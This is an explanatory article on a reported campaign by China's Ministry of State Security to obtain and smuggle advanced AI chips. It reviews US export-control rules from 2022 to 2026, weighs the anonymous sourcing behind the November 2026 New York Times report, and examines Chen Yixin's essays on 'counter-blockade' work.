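# China's Ministry of State Security and the Reported Team for Acquiring and Smuggling AI Chips

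## The ministry, the chips and the export controls

On 21 November 2026, Chris Buckley and Julian E. Barnes reported in The New York Times that China's Ministry of State Security had spent at least two years on a secret campaign to obtain advanced AI chips by evading Western export restrictions. According to The Hitavada's *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026), current and former security officials from Asia, the United States and Europe told the reporters that the minister, Chen Yixin, had set up a team to help Chinese companies acquire and smuggle the chips and to gather intelligence on the industry.

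The ministry is separate from China's police and its army, and much of what Chinese firms did to get access to American chips was legal at the time.

### The Ministry of State Security

The ministry is China's main civilian agency for foreign intelligence and counter-espionage. Its officers hunt foreign spies inside China, run agents and hackers abroad, and watch people the leadership regards as a political threat. The Ministry of Public Security handles ordinary policing, and the People's Liberation Army handles military intelligence.

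The division of responsibilities among the three has changed over time. The political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2025), in *Counter-Espionage and State Security*, traces the ministry to 1983, when the leadership merged the police ministry's counter-intelligence department with the Communist Party's Central Investigation Department. China was opening to foreign business, and the leadership acted partly out of fear that spies might arrive with it. The new ministry staffed its provincial bureaus largely with former police, while the army remained dominant in foreign intelligence. The ministry therefore focused on domestic security at first, and Greitens stresses that this work has continued. Its reputation for hacking foreign targets is more recent. Analysts she cites think that hackers tied to the ministry have probably overtaken the army's in skill and range in the past several years.

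Outsiders know little about the ministry's size. The historian Calder Walton puts its staff at 800,000, compared with about 480,000 for the Soviet KGB at its height, but his figure for the ministry comes from one unnamed FBI official.

For most of the ministry's history, a local state security bureau answered both to the ministry's own hierarchy and to the local party committee for political and legal affairs, which controlled its staff numbers and most of its budget. Reforms in 2016 and 2017 put the system under what Chinese officials call "vertical leadership", and the power to appoint and supervise local officers appears to have passed to the ministry's own party committee one level up. The analyst Edward Schwarck, whom Greitens quotes, considers this the most important change in Chinese civilian intelligence since 1983. The reforms make a nationwide effort run from the minister's office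 more plausible than it would have been in 2010, but they are not evidence that one exists.

Xi Jinping did not trust the ministry at first. He took power soon after the authorities had reportedly broken up a large network of American informants, some of them inside the ministry. The ministry was also rumoured to be under the influence of Zhou Yongkang, a security chief whom Xi later purged. Xi reshuffled the ministry and disciplined its officers, and then relied on it heavily. His "comprehensive state security concept" of 2014 treats foreign subversion and unrest at home as one linked danger, which closely matches the ministry's job. A Counter-Espionage Law followed that year. Lawmakers widened its definition of spying in 2023, around the time the authorities detained employees of several foreign firms.

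Chen Yixin became minister in late 2022. He was born in Zhejiang province in 1959, earned a degree in physics, and worked in the province as a senior aide to Xi from 2002 to 2007. He later ran the city of Wuhan, and in 2018 he became secretary-general of the party commission that oversees the police, the courts and the security services. In that post he announced a loyalty campaign that included the Ministry of State Security. As minister he has overseen closer scrutiny of foreign businesses, and the ministry opened a public social media account in July 2023. In 2024 he gave newly appointed department and bureau heads a list of eight qualities to develop, including scientific and technological literacy. By April 2026 he was writing in a party journal about struggle against foreign technology "blockades", according to *紐時：中國國安部秘密推動AI晶片「反封鎖」行動至少2年* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese account of the Times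 report.

### Why the chips matter

AI developers want chips in bulk because training a large model takes so much computation. Such a model is in effect a very long list of numbers, and training repeatedly compares the model's output with examples and slightly adjusts those numbers. Nearly all of this work is multiplication, and most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a processor that does thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary one. Nvidia designs its data-centre chips to work this way. A single chip would still need lifetimes to train a leading model, so developers wire thousands together and divide the work. They then need more chips to run the finished model for its users. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips in the months before November 2026, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne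 as *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

When the controls began in late 2022, American officials feared that China would use the chips to break encryption and design new weapons, according to 陳. The Bureau of Industry and Security's newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives a longer list of concerns: weapons of mass destruction, conventional arms, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

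A customs inspector cannot tell what a crate of processors will be used for, and a chip that ranks videos can also train a military model. So Washington mostly controls which chips are exported and who can buy them. The United States also claims authority over many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Nvidia's H200 is made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

### The rules since October 2022

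The Bureau of Industry and Security is the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers export rules. On 7 October 2022 it issued controls on advanced chips, chip-making equipment and supercomputer-related goods bound for China, which K&L Gates' *U.S. Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022) described as a significant tightening. The rules formally required exporters to get a licence, but for the strongest chips the bureau came to apply a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse an application unless the applicant could persuade it otherwise.

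The bureau tightened the rules twice over about the next two years. In October 2023 it kept the China-wide licence requirement and set out to close loopholes with a new chip rule, which took effect on 17 November, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. According to the bureau, companies headquartered in China have also needed a licence since 2023, wherever in the world they take delivery. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, and on more chip-making equipment. The same rule extended American jurisdiction over goods made abroad, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

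In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into licensing tiers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. It did not formally withdraw the old rule for eighteen months, and in the meantime exporters could not be sure which of the older requirements restated in it still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

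The US then loosened its policy on direct sales. On 8 December 2025 Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security implemented this in a rule published on 15 January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips.

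The January rule covers chips with a "total processing performance" score below 21,000. The score is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores a little under 16,000. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips score well above 21,000 and stayed off limits.

The relaxed review policy applied only to exports from the United States, as Covington pointed out in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Shipments to China from a third country, and transfers within China, still faced a presumption of denial. An H200 from a Taiwanese factory therefore had to enter the United States, incur a 25 per cent tariff and pass tests at an independent laboratory before it could go to a Chinese customer.

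On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or Macau, even if the company itself is in Singapore or Malaysia. A spokesperson told reporters that the guidance merely clarified requirements "in place since 2023", according to Quartz (2026). Much of the trade press saw it differently. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* describes the earlier purchases as legal and says they became possible after the government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. One source told the South China Morning Post that the servers bought this way probably numbered in the hundreds of thousands, but this is one person's guess. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that the guidance did not require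 data centres to switch off what they already had.

Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November 2026 that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, to China. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Washington's approval of ten Chinese buyers, among them Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, still stood. But AsiaOne reported that Beijing had restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology, and that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Chinese approval to go further.

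By late 2026, China was at least as much of an obstacle to buying H200s as the United States was. This is slightly at odds with a state campaign to smuggle chips, but the two can coexist, since a government may want to keep its companies from relying on a licensed, second-best chip and still want to get the best ones by other means.

#### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Accounts differ on whether the newest rule is a proposal or already law. It is law. The bureau announced it on 15 November 2026, in Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), as an "interim final rule", a form that lets an agency put a rule into effect and take comments afterwards. It appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 19 November and took effect that day, Morrison Foerster confirm. The comment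 period runs until 19 January 2027, which may be why some writers took the text for a draft. (Anyone searching the text for "artificial intelligence" will find little. Under a recent executive order its drafters write "Super Intelligence" instead.)

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined processing score above 12,000,000, in one data centre or across several that work as a unit. About 760 H200s reach that threshold, and a cluster of 10,000 would have about thirteen times that score. The bureau exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick products for online shoppers.

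Under a separate provision, exporters now need a licence to send any advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Shipments to American-owned buyers that meet reporting conditions are exempt.

### Licensed sale, smuggling and offshore computing

Chinese companies have thus had several ways of getting at restricted chips, and only smuggling is illegal by definition.

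A licensed sale is an export that the US government has approved. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of Hopper products to China under license in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026.

Smuggling means moving controlled chips to a barred buyer or country without a licence, often behind a false customer. In a case that federal prosecutors in New York made public on 19 March 2026, a South-East Asian company allegedly posed as the buyer of servers containing Nvidia chips, while the people behind the scheme repackaged the servers and sent them on to China. Prosecutors say the same people also set out thousands of dummy servers to satisfy inspectors (范, 2026, *中共國安部追AI晶片 美查走私鏈*). The courts have yet to rule on these allegations.

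Offshore computing lets a Chinese company use chips without bringing them into China. The company rents time on processors in a foreign data centre, for example in Malaysia, sends its data over a network and gets the results back. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and served Chinese customers this way.

For years this was lawful because the bureau counted sending a chip across a border as an export, but not using the chip to run calculations for a distant customer. The bureau took that position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The data centre still had to have acquired its chips lawfully. In May 2025 the bureau also warned cloud providers that Chinese customers might be training models for military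 intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, and that it might treat a provider as having known about it, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*.

| Route | October 2022 to 14 January 2026 | 15 January to 18 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sale of H200-class chips to a company in China | Lawful only with a licence, which the bureau would normally refuse | Lawful with a licence, case by case | Unchanged, though Nvidia has stopped shipping |
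| Smuggling | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Purchase by a Chinese-owned company abroad | Licence needed since 2023 on the bureau's reading; many treated it as unnecessary from May 2025 | Disputed until 31 May, when the bureau restated the requirement | Licence needed |
| Offshore computing for a Chinese company | Generally lawful, apart from military and weapons uses | Generally lawful, with the same exceptions | Supplying chips for it needs a licence above the threshold |

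In the November rule, the bureau makes assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese customers. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls these assertions significant but contestable, so a company that thought it was compliant in 2025 may still have to defend that position. Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The bureau warns that those that do not may "face future export restrictions".

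## What officials said about the team, and on whose word

The officials told Buckley and Barnes that the campaign has run for at least two years and that Chen's team reports directly to him. They said the team helps Chinese companies acquire and smuggle chips, and also gathers intelligence on the chip industry and its supply chains.

This section relies on summaries of the Times report by news agencies and newspapers, not on the article itself. The summaries mostly agree on what the officials claimed, but less on who claimed it. Those differences matter because almost all the sources are unnamed.

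### The claims one by one

The fullest agency summary, by the Press Trust of India (PTI), appeared in the Nagaland Post as *China's spy agency made AI chips priority* (2026). PTI describes the team as a working group under Chen that leads the effort. Faisal (2026), in *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign*, an article for the Pakistani technology site Paktechstan, reports that several foreign officials told the Times about the team's direct line to Chen. The summaries credit the other claims to the officials as a group, so a reader cannot tell whether one person or ten confirmed the smuggling.

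A direct line to the minister would let the team bypass the ministry's bureaus, get quick decisions, and limit how many people know what it does. A direct line does not show how big the team is, because a working group can be a few officials who meet once a month or a large staff with its own budget.

The smuggling claim is the most serious, and its wording varies the most. PTI and Faisal both write that the team helps companies "acquire and smuggle" chips. 陳, writing for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, says the team helps companies acquire chips and "even" smuggle them. 范 writes that the team helps companies get past export limits and obtain controlled chips, but does not mention smuggling among its duties. *NYT*, by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, presents buying the chips and smuggling them into China as the team's aims, which leaves open how much the team has achieved.

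These differences in wording may only be accidents of translation, but acquiring and smuggling are legally different. For much of the past two years, Chinese companies could use restricted chips abroad without smuggling them. If the team helped Chinese companies get access to chips by finding them data centres in Malaysia, in most cases nobody involved would have broken American export law. None of the summaries distinguishes between legal and illegal routes in the team's work.

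They do not describe the help either. The ministry could provide money or a front company, introduce a buyer to a willing distributor, or warn a smuggler about an investigation. It could also tell Chinese customs to let a shipment through, which would be useful now that Beijing restricts imports of Nvidia's H200. Some of these would mean that the ministry organises smuggling, and others only that it occasionally helps smugglers.

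The claim about intelligence gathering is the easiest to believe, because spying on foreign industry is ordinary work for the ministry. Peter Mattis, a former CIA counter-intelligence analyst who heads the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, made this general point two weeks before the Times report. He said Chinese intelligence services prioritize the technology sector and want to know what the industry is doing, what specifications it is developing and how to influence its decisions. His remarks appear in *揭露黃仁勳身邊「女共諜黃樂」來自中國國安部 紐時：任務是蒐集他的情報* (張, 2026).

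Intelligence gathering would also make smuggling easier. An officer who knows which distributors hold stock, which ports rarely inspect servers and how Nvidia checks where its products end up can tell a buyer where to go. The same information would help Chinese chip designers and officials who negotiate with Washington. According to PTI, the team studies the semiconductor sector as a whole, while Anadolu says it studies the supply chains of Chinese companies. Anadolu's version may be a mistake, but a ministry that wanted to help those companies would need to know what they lacked.

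According to Anadolu and Faisal, the team was assigned to support "counter-blockade" work, the official phrase for overcoming foreign restrictions on technology and the theme of Chen's April essay. PTI adds that a party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, coordinates "the effort". Xi created the commission in 2023, and Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, leads it. But PTI mentions "the effort" right after a sentence about Xi's general drive for technological self-reliance, so the commission may be coordinating that drive and have little to do with the chip campaign. 陳 describes the commission's job in the broader way, as getting ministries, companies and research institutes to work together on technology.

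Apart from the officials, the summaries quote one named analyst on the ministry's methods, Alex Joske, an Australian who studies Chinese intelligence. The table lists the source of each claim.

| Claim | Source cited | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The campaign has run for at least two years | Unnamed serving and former officials | A start date, and the event the officials count from |
| Chen created a team that reports directly to him | Unnamed officials; "multiple foreign officials", according to Faisal | The team's date of creation, size, budget, members and day-to-day head |
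| The team helps companies acquire and smuggle chips | Unnamed officials | Any company helped, any number of chips, a single named shipment |
| The team collects intelligence on the chip industry and its supply chains | Unnamed officials | Any target, and anything the team has learned |
| The team's assignment is "counter-blockade" work | Unnamed officials for the assignment; Chen's published essay for the phrase | A document that connects the phrase to the team |
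| The ministry uses business covers and people who do not know whom they work for | Alex Joske, according to Anadolu Ajansı and 陳; officials, according to Faisal | An example that the source ties to this team |
| The ministry has made AI competition with the United States a long-term priority | Joske, and Chen's published essays | Any figure for staff or money moved to the task |
| A party commission coordinates the wider effort | The Times report, without a more specific source in the summaries | An instruction from the commission to the ministry |

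The public documents in the table support claims about the ministry's priorities, but the only evidence for the team itself comes from sources the reporters did not name.

The gaps also leave the scale of the team's work almost completely open. All four main claims would be true if Chen had asked five officials to keep him informed about chips and to help companies where they could, and one of them had once put a buyer in touch with a smuggler. They would also be true if several hundred officers were running shell companies across South-East Asia. The officials' claims, as the summaries give them, do not support the larger operation over the smaller one, though most readers will probably imagine something closer to the larger one and may be right.

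### When the campaign and the team could have started

The officials said the campaign had been running for "at least" two years. Since the report was published on 21 November 2026, that would mean the campaign began no later than November 2024, and it may have begun earlier.

The earliest date depends on what one counts as the campaign. An operation to evade the American controls could not have begun before they existed, so it would have started between October 2022 and November 2024. The ministry may well have been collecting intelligence on foreign chip companies long before then, but that would have been a more familiar kind of industrial espionage.

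Chen cannot have created the team before he became minister in late 2022, and none of the summaries gives it a date separate from the campaign's. PTI's statement that the ministry set up the group "to lead the effort" may mean that the two began together, in which case the team existed by November 2024. But Chen may instead have set it up in 2025 or even 2026 to take charge of work his officers were already doing. As far as the summaries show, the officials said only that the campaign was at least two years old, so the team may be younger than that.

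The phrase "at least two years" may also reflect when the officials learned of the campaign rather than when the ministry began it. An intelligence service that first noticed the campaign in the autumn of 2024 could accurately describe it in November 2026 as at least two years old, whether it had begun the week before or in 2022. A former official would have known only about events up to the date of leaving, plus whatever colleagues passed on later.

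The presumption of denial was in force throughout the window, so when the campaign began, Chinese companies had hardly any lawful way to get the strongest chips inside China. According to the summaries, the officials describe the team the same way for that period and for 2026, when licensing was looser. Nobody has said whether the team adapted, perhaps by leaving the H200 to licensed buyers and looking for the Blackwell chips that stayed off limits.

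Headline writers moved the dates in both directions. Faisal's headline refers to a "two-year campaign" that the agency "ran", which suggests that it lasted exactly two years and was over. In the first sentence of the same article, the campaign has been running for "at least two years", with no sign of an end. Ilie (2026), in the Romanian headline *Cu mai mulți ani înainte de scandalul de spionaj de la Nvidia*, puts the start "several years" before the Nvidia scandal. Anadolu's headline has only "years before". The scandal broke in October and November 2026, so a campaign that began by November 2024 started about two years earlier or more, and Anadolu's wording is defensible. "Several years" may also prove correct, but it goes further than the officials did.

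### Joske's remarks and other changes in the retelling

The most consequential change is that Faisal attributes to "officials" nearly the same remark about the ministry's methods that Anadolu attributes to Joske. Anadolu identifies him as director of security practice at the consultancy Garnaut Global and quotes him directly, in translation. He says that the ministry sometimes uses front organisations and researchers to collect information on foreign AI technology, and that it is quite willing to use people as "assets" without telling them directly that they are working for it. 陳 also credits Joske, in paraphrase, with the point about commercial covers and people who are not told.

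Joske is very probably the source. Two outlets writing in different languages name him, and one of them puts the words in quotation marks. A hurried summary of an article based on official sources could easily attribute everything in it to unnamed "officials". Some officials may have said the same thing, but the summaries that name Joske do not mention it.

The remark is Joske's description, as a researcher, of how the ministry usually works, and he could have said the same about aviation or biotechnology. It makes the officials' account more plausible, since it shows that the methods would be normal for the ministry, but it adds no new information about the team. If an intelligence official had made the remark, it could have reflected secret reporting about this particular campaign.

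Someone who sincerely denies working for the ministry may still have been useful to it. An unwitting asset might be a sales manager who believes a business partner in Shanghai wants market research, or a trader who thinks the customer is an ordinary cloud company. American officials have alleged that the ministry was working with Alice Huang of Megaspeed to spy on Nvidia's chief executive. Joske's general remark about unwitting assets does not establish whether she knew of any such connection.

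Anadolu also quotes a second comment from Joske, who thinks Chen is signalling to the party leadership and to his own service that the ministry has made AI competition with the United States a long-term matter of the highest priority. This is Joske's interpretation of Chen's conduct, presumably of his published essays, which anyone can read and dispute. It would explain why a minister who has promised the leadership results might want a team under his own control, but Joske is not reporting here that Chen created one.

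Anadolu also changed the description of the officials, attributing the Times report to "sector officials", which a Turkish reader could easily take to mean people in the chip industry. PTI, 陳, 范 and Faisal all describe them as current and former security or intelligence officials from Asia, the United States and Europe, and they are surely right. The difference is important because an industry executive and an intelligence officer would know different things and have different reasons to talk.

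Faisal describes the article's details as previously unreported. That may be true of most of them, but the Taiwanese press had already reported a chip group under Chen. On 10 November, eleven days before the Times report, 三立新聞網, a Taiwanese broadcaster's news site, published *美掌握黃樂直接受命國安部長陳一新！直屬「中共人工智慧晶片組」*, which reports that American intelligence places Alice Huang in an "AI chip group" that answers directly to Chen. In the site's follow-up, *黃樂直接受命中共國安部長！他曝任務目的恐「重中之重」*, the Taiwanese activist Chang Yu-meng repeats the claim, which the article also credits to American intelligence circles.

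The Taiwanese stories may be early confirmation of the team, but they could just as well come from the same American information, passed to Taipei before the Times reporters had finished their work, or from a rumour that grew as it spread. The summaries of the Times report describe the ministry as working with Alice Huang, but they do not describe her as a member of Chen's team. Merging the two versions therefore produces a stronger allegation than the Times report contains. Four days later 三立新聞網 carried a Wall Street Journal story about a large Chinese spy network that targets AI and chip technology, so by 21 November the general idea was familiar even if the details of the team were not.

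### How far to trust the officials

Officials from three regions are better sources than officials from one. An American official may have a stake in Washington's argument over chip exports, which a European or Asian official is less likely to share. Services in different places also have access to different information. An Asian service may be able to watch the warehouses and freight companies the chips pass through, while an American one may know more about Nvidia and its customers. If each service had concluded separately that Chen runs a chip team, the claim would be strong.

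The officials may not have learned this independently. Allied governments share intelligence, and an official in Europe who confirms a fact may have read it in a report from Washington. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three officials has a one in five chance of being wrong about the team. The chance that all three are wrong is one in 125 if their information is independent, but still one in five if they all relied on the same report.

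Some evidence suggests that American surveillance lies behind part of the wider story. An earlier Times article, published on 6 November, relied on people briefed on an American surveillance operation, according to 張, and American agencies had been monitoring Alice Huang electronically for at least a year. The officials behind the report of 21 November may have drawn on the same material or on something else. The summaries do not identify the countries in Asia or Europe, give the number of officials, or describe how any of them knew.

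The claims also require different kinds of access. Anyone who follows the trade closely can find out that Chinese buyers obtain restricted chips through false customers. But an official can learn who reports to Chen only from an informant inside the ministry, an intercepted message, or a colleague who has one of these. Such access must be rare, especially after the reported break-up of the American informant network. So the claim that the team reports directly to Chen is the most likely to come from a single original source, even though it is the only one that Faisal attributes specifically to several foreign officials.

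The officials may also have had motives for speaking. The Times report came out two days after the new American rule on remote access took effect, early in the comment period. Evidence that a Chinese spy agency organises smuggling helps anyone who wants to keep the rule or make it stricter. Unnamed former officials had already used the press in this argument. In July 2026 several told Politico that slow decisions at the Bureau of Industry and Security might let Beijing obtain thousands of advanced American chips, according to TechNews 科技新報's *美媒：美監管機構未盡責，數千高階晶片恐流向北京* (2026). The White House replied that the anonymous attacks only proved how decisive and valuable the official in charge was.

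張 writes that Donald Trump received a briefing in 2025 about Chinese intelligence and Nvidia's chief executive and chose not to act. Officials who thought this was a mistake may also have gone to reporters out of frustration. Asian officials may have had other reasons, since a government whose ports and companies keep turning up in smuggling cases would rather be seen as the victim of a foreign spy agency than as careless. These motives don't mean that anyone lied. People with an interest in a policy often know a great deal about it, and officials can be sincere and still choose the most alarming true description. Here, for example, they could have said "smuggle" to describe help that was mostly legal.

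The fact that nobody has produced a document about the team is weak evidence against its existence, because outsiders would see no papers whether the ministry was keeping them secret or there was no team. Even the Central Science and Technology Commission, whose existence is public, has not published its budget or plans, according to Anadolu.

The missing shipments are a better reason for doubt. Shipping servers leaves customs entries, invoices and company registrations. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and corporate records to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China. If the team has been moving chips for two years or more, some of them have very likely left a similar trail. But public records would probably not show who asked for the shipments.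 As 范 points out, American charging papers in chip cases do not name the ministry. One possible explanation, based on Joske's remark, is that smugglers who do not know the ministry is involved cannot tell prosecutors about it.

It is reasonable to think the ministry hid any link to the team, but that explanation would fit every failure to find one. The allegation therefore needs evidence of at least one transaction in which a ministry officer chose the buyer, paid for the chips or protected the people who carried them.

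The officials' claims therefore deserve different degrees of trust. The ministry almost certainly gathers intelligence on the chip industry, since such agencies do this and its minister writes publicly about the importance of the subject. Chen probably has a team for chips. Officials from several countries would be unlikely to invent one, and it fits his stated priorities, although one mistaken report could be the source of all their statements. The claim that the team helps companies smuggle chips is plausible, but it has the least support relative to its seriousness. The officials gave no example of this, or at least none that appears in the summaries.

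### Responses up to December 2026

The ministry did not answer the Times's questions about the campaign, according to Faisal. Its silence is hard to interpret because intelligence agencies usually decline to discuss alleged operations, whether or not they are real. A denial would have been no more informative. The ministry could have replied publicly through its social media account.

Several summaries include a Chinese denial, but its placement shows that it concerns Alice Huang rather than the team. PTI reports that China rejected "the espionage allegations" as "pure fabrication" after several paragraphs about Huang, her family's companies and the Chinese military. 陳 places the denial directly after the allegation that Chinese intelligence worked with her. Earlier in the month, 張 reports, Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, had dismissed the Times's reporting on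 her as baseless and meant to smear China. Beijing would no doubt say the same about the team, but these statements do not address it.

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, appeared on three Sunday political programmes on 22 November, the day after the report came out, and he too addressed a slightly different matter. According to 黃 (2026), in *司法部查黃樂 走私網新人物浮上檯面*, he confirmed that the United States was investigating both Alice Huang and Megaspeed, and he acknowledged that some chips had gone where they should not have. He declined to give details and left the Justice Department, the regulators and Nvidia's board to establish the facts. Few people are better placed to know whether American agencies believe the team exists, but in 黃's account of the interviews, Clayton neither confirms nor denies its existence.

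Congress also focused on Nvidia, whose former chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a closed interview to the House of Representatives on 1 December. Afterwards Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of wilful blindness to the security questions around Nvidia's chips, according to DIGITIMES's *手機及電腦曾獨留黃樂身邊 美國議員質疑黃仁勳國安風險判斷* (2026). Mast also said that Huang had sometimes left his phone or computer alone with Alice Huang. If accurate, this shows an opportunity for spying, but it has no direct bearing on whether Chen's team exists or has ever moved a chip.

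On 23 November 范 warned readers not to treat the intelligence officials' statements as proof of state-directed smuggling, since no court had made such a finding. He told them to watch for a new indictment in which the Justice Department connects the ministry to particular chip transactions.

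## The ministry's public turn to "counter-blockade" work, 2023 to 2026

Between 2024 and September 2026 Chen Yixin published at least five signed articles that deal in part with foreign limits on Chinese technology. The articles show what Chen wants the leadership and his own officers to think the ministry is for, but they cannot settle whether a smuggling operation exists, because no minister would announce one in a party journal. In April 2026 he listed the fight against "blockades" among the country's security struggles, alongside those against espionage and terrorism. Under that heading he mostly asked for research in China and protection of Chinese secrets.

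### The Central Science and Technology Commission

Chen's articles are part of a wider push for technological self-reliance that Xi Jinping directs through the Communist Party. When Xi created the Central Science and Technology Commission (中央科技委员会) in 2023, he placed it above the existing ministries, according to Anadolu Ajansı. That position is useful because Chinese ministries are formally equal in rank and can ignore one another's requests.

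Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang leads the commission, and his recent public engagements on technology have been about research and infrastructure. On 30 April 2026 he chaired a meeting in Shanghai at which Xi asked for basic research to get a larger share of science funding. *理论学习参考* (2026), a party study bulletin at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, lists the eight people who spoke before Xi, including the science and education ministers and the head of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. None of the eight was from the security services. In May Ding toured energy and computing sites in and around Beijing and called computing power an important measure of national strength, according to a Xinhua report that 陳 cites.

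No account of the Times report places the team under the commission, except possibly the Press Trust of India's, whose sentence about "the effort" is ambiguous. 陳 treats the chip operation as part of Beijing's wider drive to become self-reliant and catch up with American computing power.

The commission may therefore have set the goal of more computing power and left the ministry to decide how to contribute. Ding may also know about the team, or even have asked for it. Outsiders cannot check any of this because there are no published plans or budget to consult.

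### Chen's articles before April 2026

In 2024, before he used the word "blockade" as a heading, Chen wrote *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, an article marking ten years of Xi's security concept. It called for greater technological self-reliance and better ways of countering foreign sanctions.

His tone was sharper in September 2025. In a magazine run by China's internet regulator, he accused certain countries of suppressing China's cyber technology industry and obstructing its cooperation with others. He called this the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity, according to Jiang (2025), in *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*.

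Late that year Chen set out the ministry's work up to 2030 in Study Times, a party journal. StratNews Global's *China's Intelligence Chief Outlines Hardline Five-Year Security Plan* lists five struggles from the article: against subversion, foreign hegemony, separatism, terrorism and espionage. Chen also warned in the article of attempts to cut China off from advanced technology, but did not list this as a separate struggle. Jabin Jacob, a China specialist quoted by StratNews Global, thought the article contained few new ideas and mattered mainly for setting out the party's existing thinking so systematically.

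Anadolu quotes a harsher passage from an article Chen wrote for a party publication in 2025. In it, he complains that some countries are doing everything they can to strangle China in critical technologies, and compares the contest between the great powers to hand-to-hand fighting. Anadolu does not name the publication, but the source is most likely the Study Times article, since the year and type of publication match.

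### The April 2026 essay

On 15 April 2026, Chen's new essay in Qiushi, the party's main theory journal, added a sixth struggle to the list, 反封锁斗争, the "counter-blockade struggle". 封锁 is the ordinary Chinese word for a blockade, and 斗争, "struggle", is the party's usual term for a long effort against an opponent. The essay is titled 提升护航高质量发展的国家安全能力. The newsletter Sinocism published an English version by the AI model Claude, *Enhancing National Security Capabilities to Escort High Quality Development* (Chen, 2026).

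Chen explains the sixth struggle in one long sentence. The table lists the sentence's main phrases in their original order, from the Chinese text in *理论学习参考*.

| Chinese phrase | Close translation | Kind of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 人工智能科技创新 | Scientific and technological innovation in AI | Domestic research |
| "卡脖子"关键技术 | Key technologies by which others have China "by the neck" | Research, though a foreign supplier could also fill the gap |
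| 关键核心技术攻关 | Concentrated work on key core technologies | Domestic research |
| "要不来、买不来、讨不来" | What China "cannot get by asking, buying or begging" | Open to more than one reading |
| 前沿科技潜在风险 | Latent risks in frontier technology | Risk assessment |
| "国之重器"专项保护 | Special protection for the "great instruments of the state" | Security at home |
| 防范境外窃取 | Guarding against theft by foreigners | Counter-espionage |

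Only the fourth phrase invites suspicion. In it, Chen says there is technology that China cannot get by asking, buying or begging, and tells his readers to solve that problem. He does not list stealing among the methods that fail, which a reader who already believes in the smuggling team will notice.

However, the party usually answers this problem with research. In a 2016 speech quoted in the same university bulletin, Xi said that money could not buy core technology and that China had to develop it for itself. He added that this did not mean working behind closed doors, because only competition with the best would show how far behind China was. Chen's previous phrase also calls for "original innovation" (原始创新), which is hard to reconcile with a hint about smuggled processors. The term "key core technologies" predates the American chip controls by at least six months. It appears in *Safeguard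 Technological Security*, a chapter by the Office of the Central National Security Commission in a party handbook published in April 2022.

Elsewhere the essay fits the claim about intelligence gathering better than the claim about smuggling. Chen wants long-term tracking of fields that matter to national security, so that officers know the background and the "latest developments" (最新动态) in each. He also calls for "combat-oriented research teams" (实战性研究团队), but their job is to forecast how situations will develop, and he does not connect them with chips. He asks for better Chinese export controls as part of the struggle against espionage, but does not mention smuggling anywhere in the essay.

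None of this is strong evidence against the smuggling claim, because Chen would have written almost the same essay whether or not he had a team that smuggles chips. Analysts who read the essay in April had no report of the team to influence them. Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026) described the sixth threat as the great powers' technology contest. Trivium expected more urgency about self-reliance and military AI, and took Chen's talk of "proactive shaping" to mean that Beijing would keep building leverage over other countries. It did not suggest that he was announcing a plan to acquire foreign chips.

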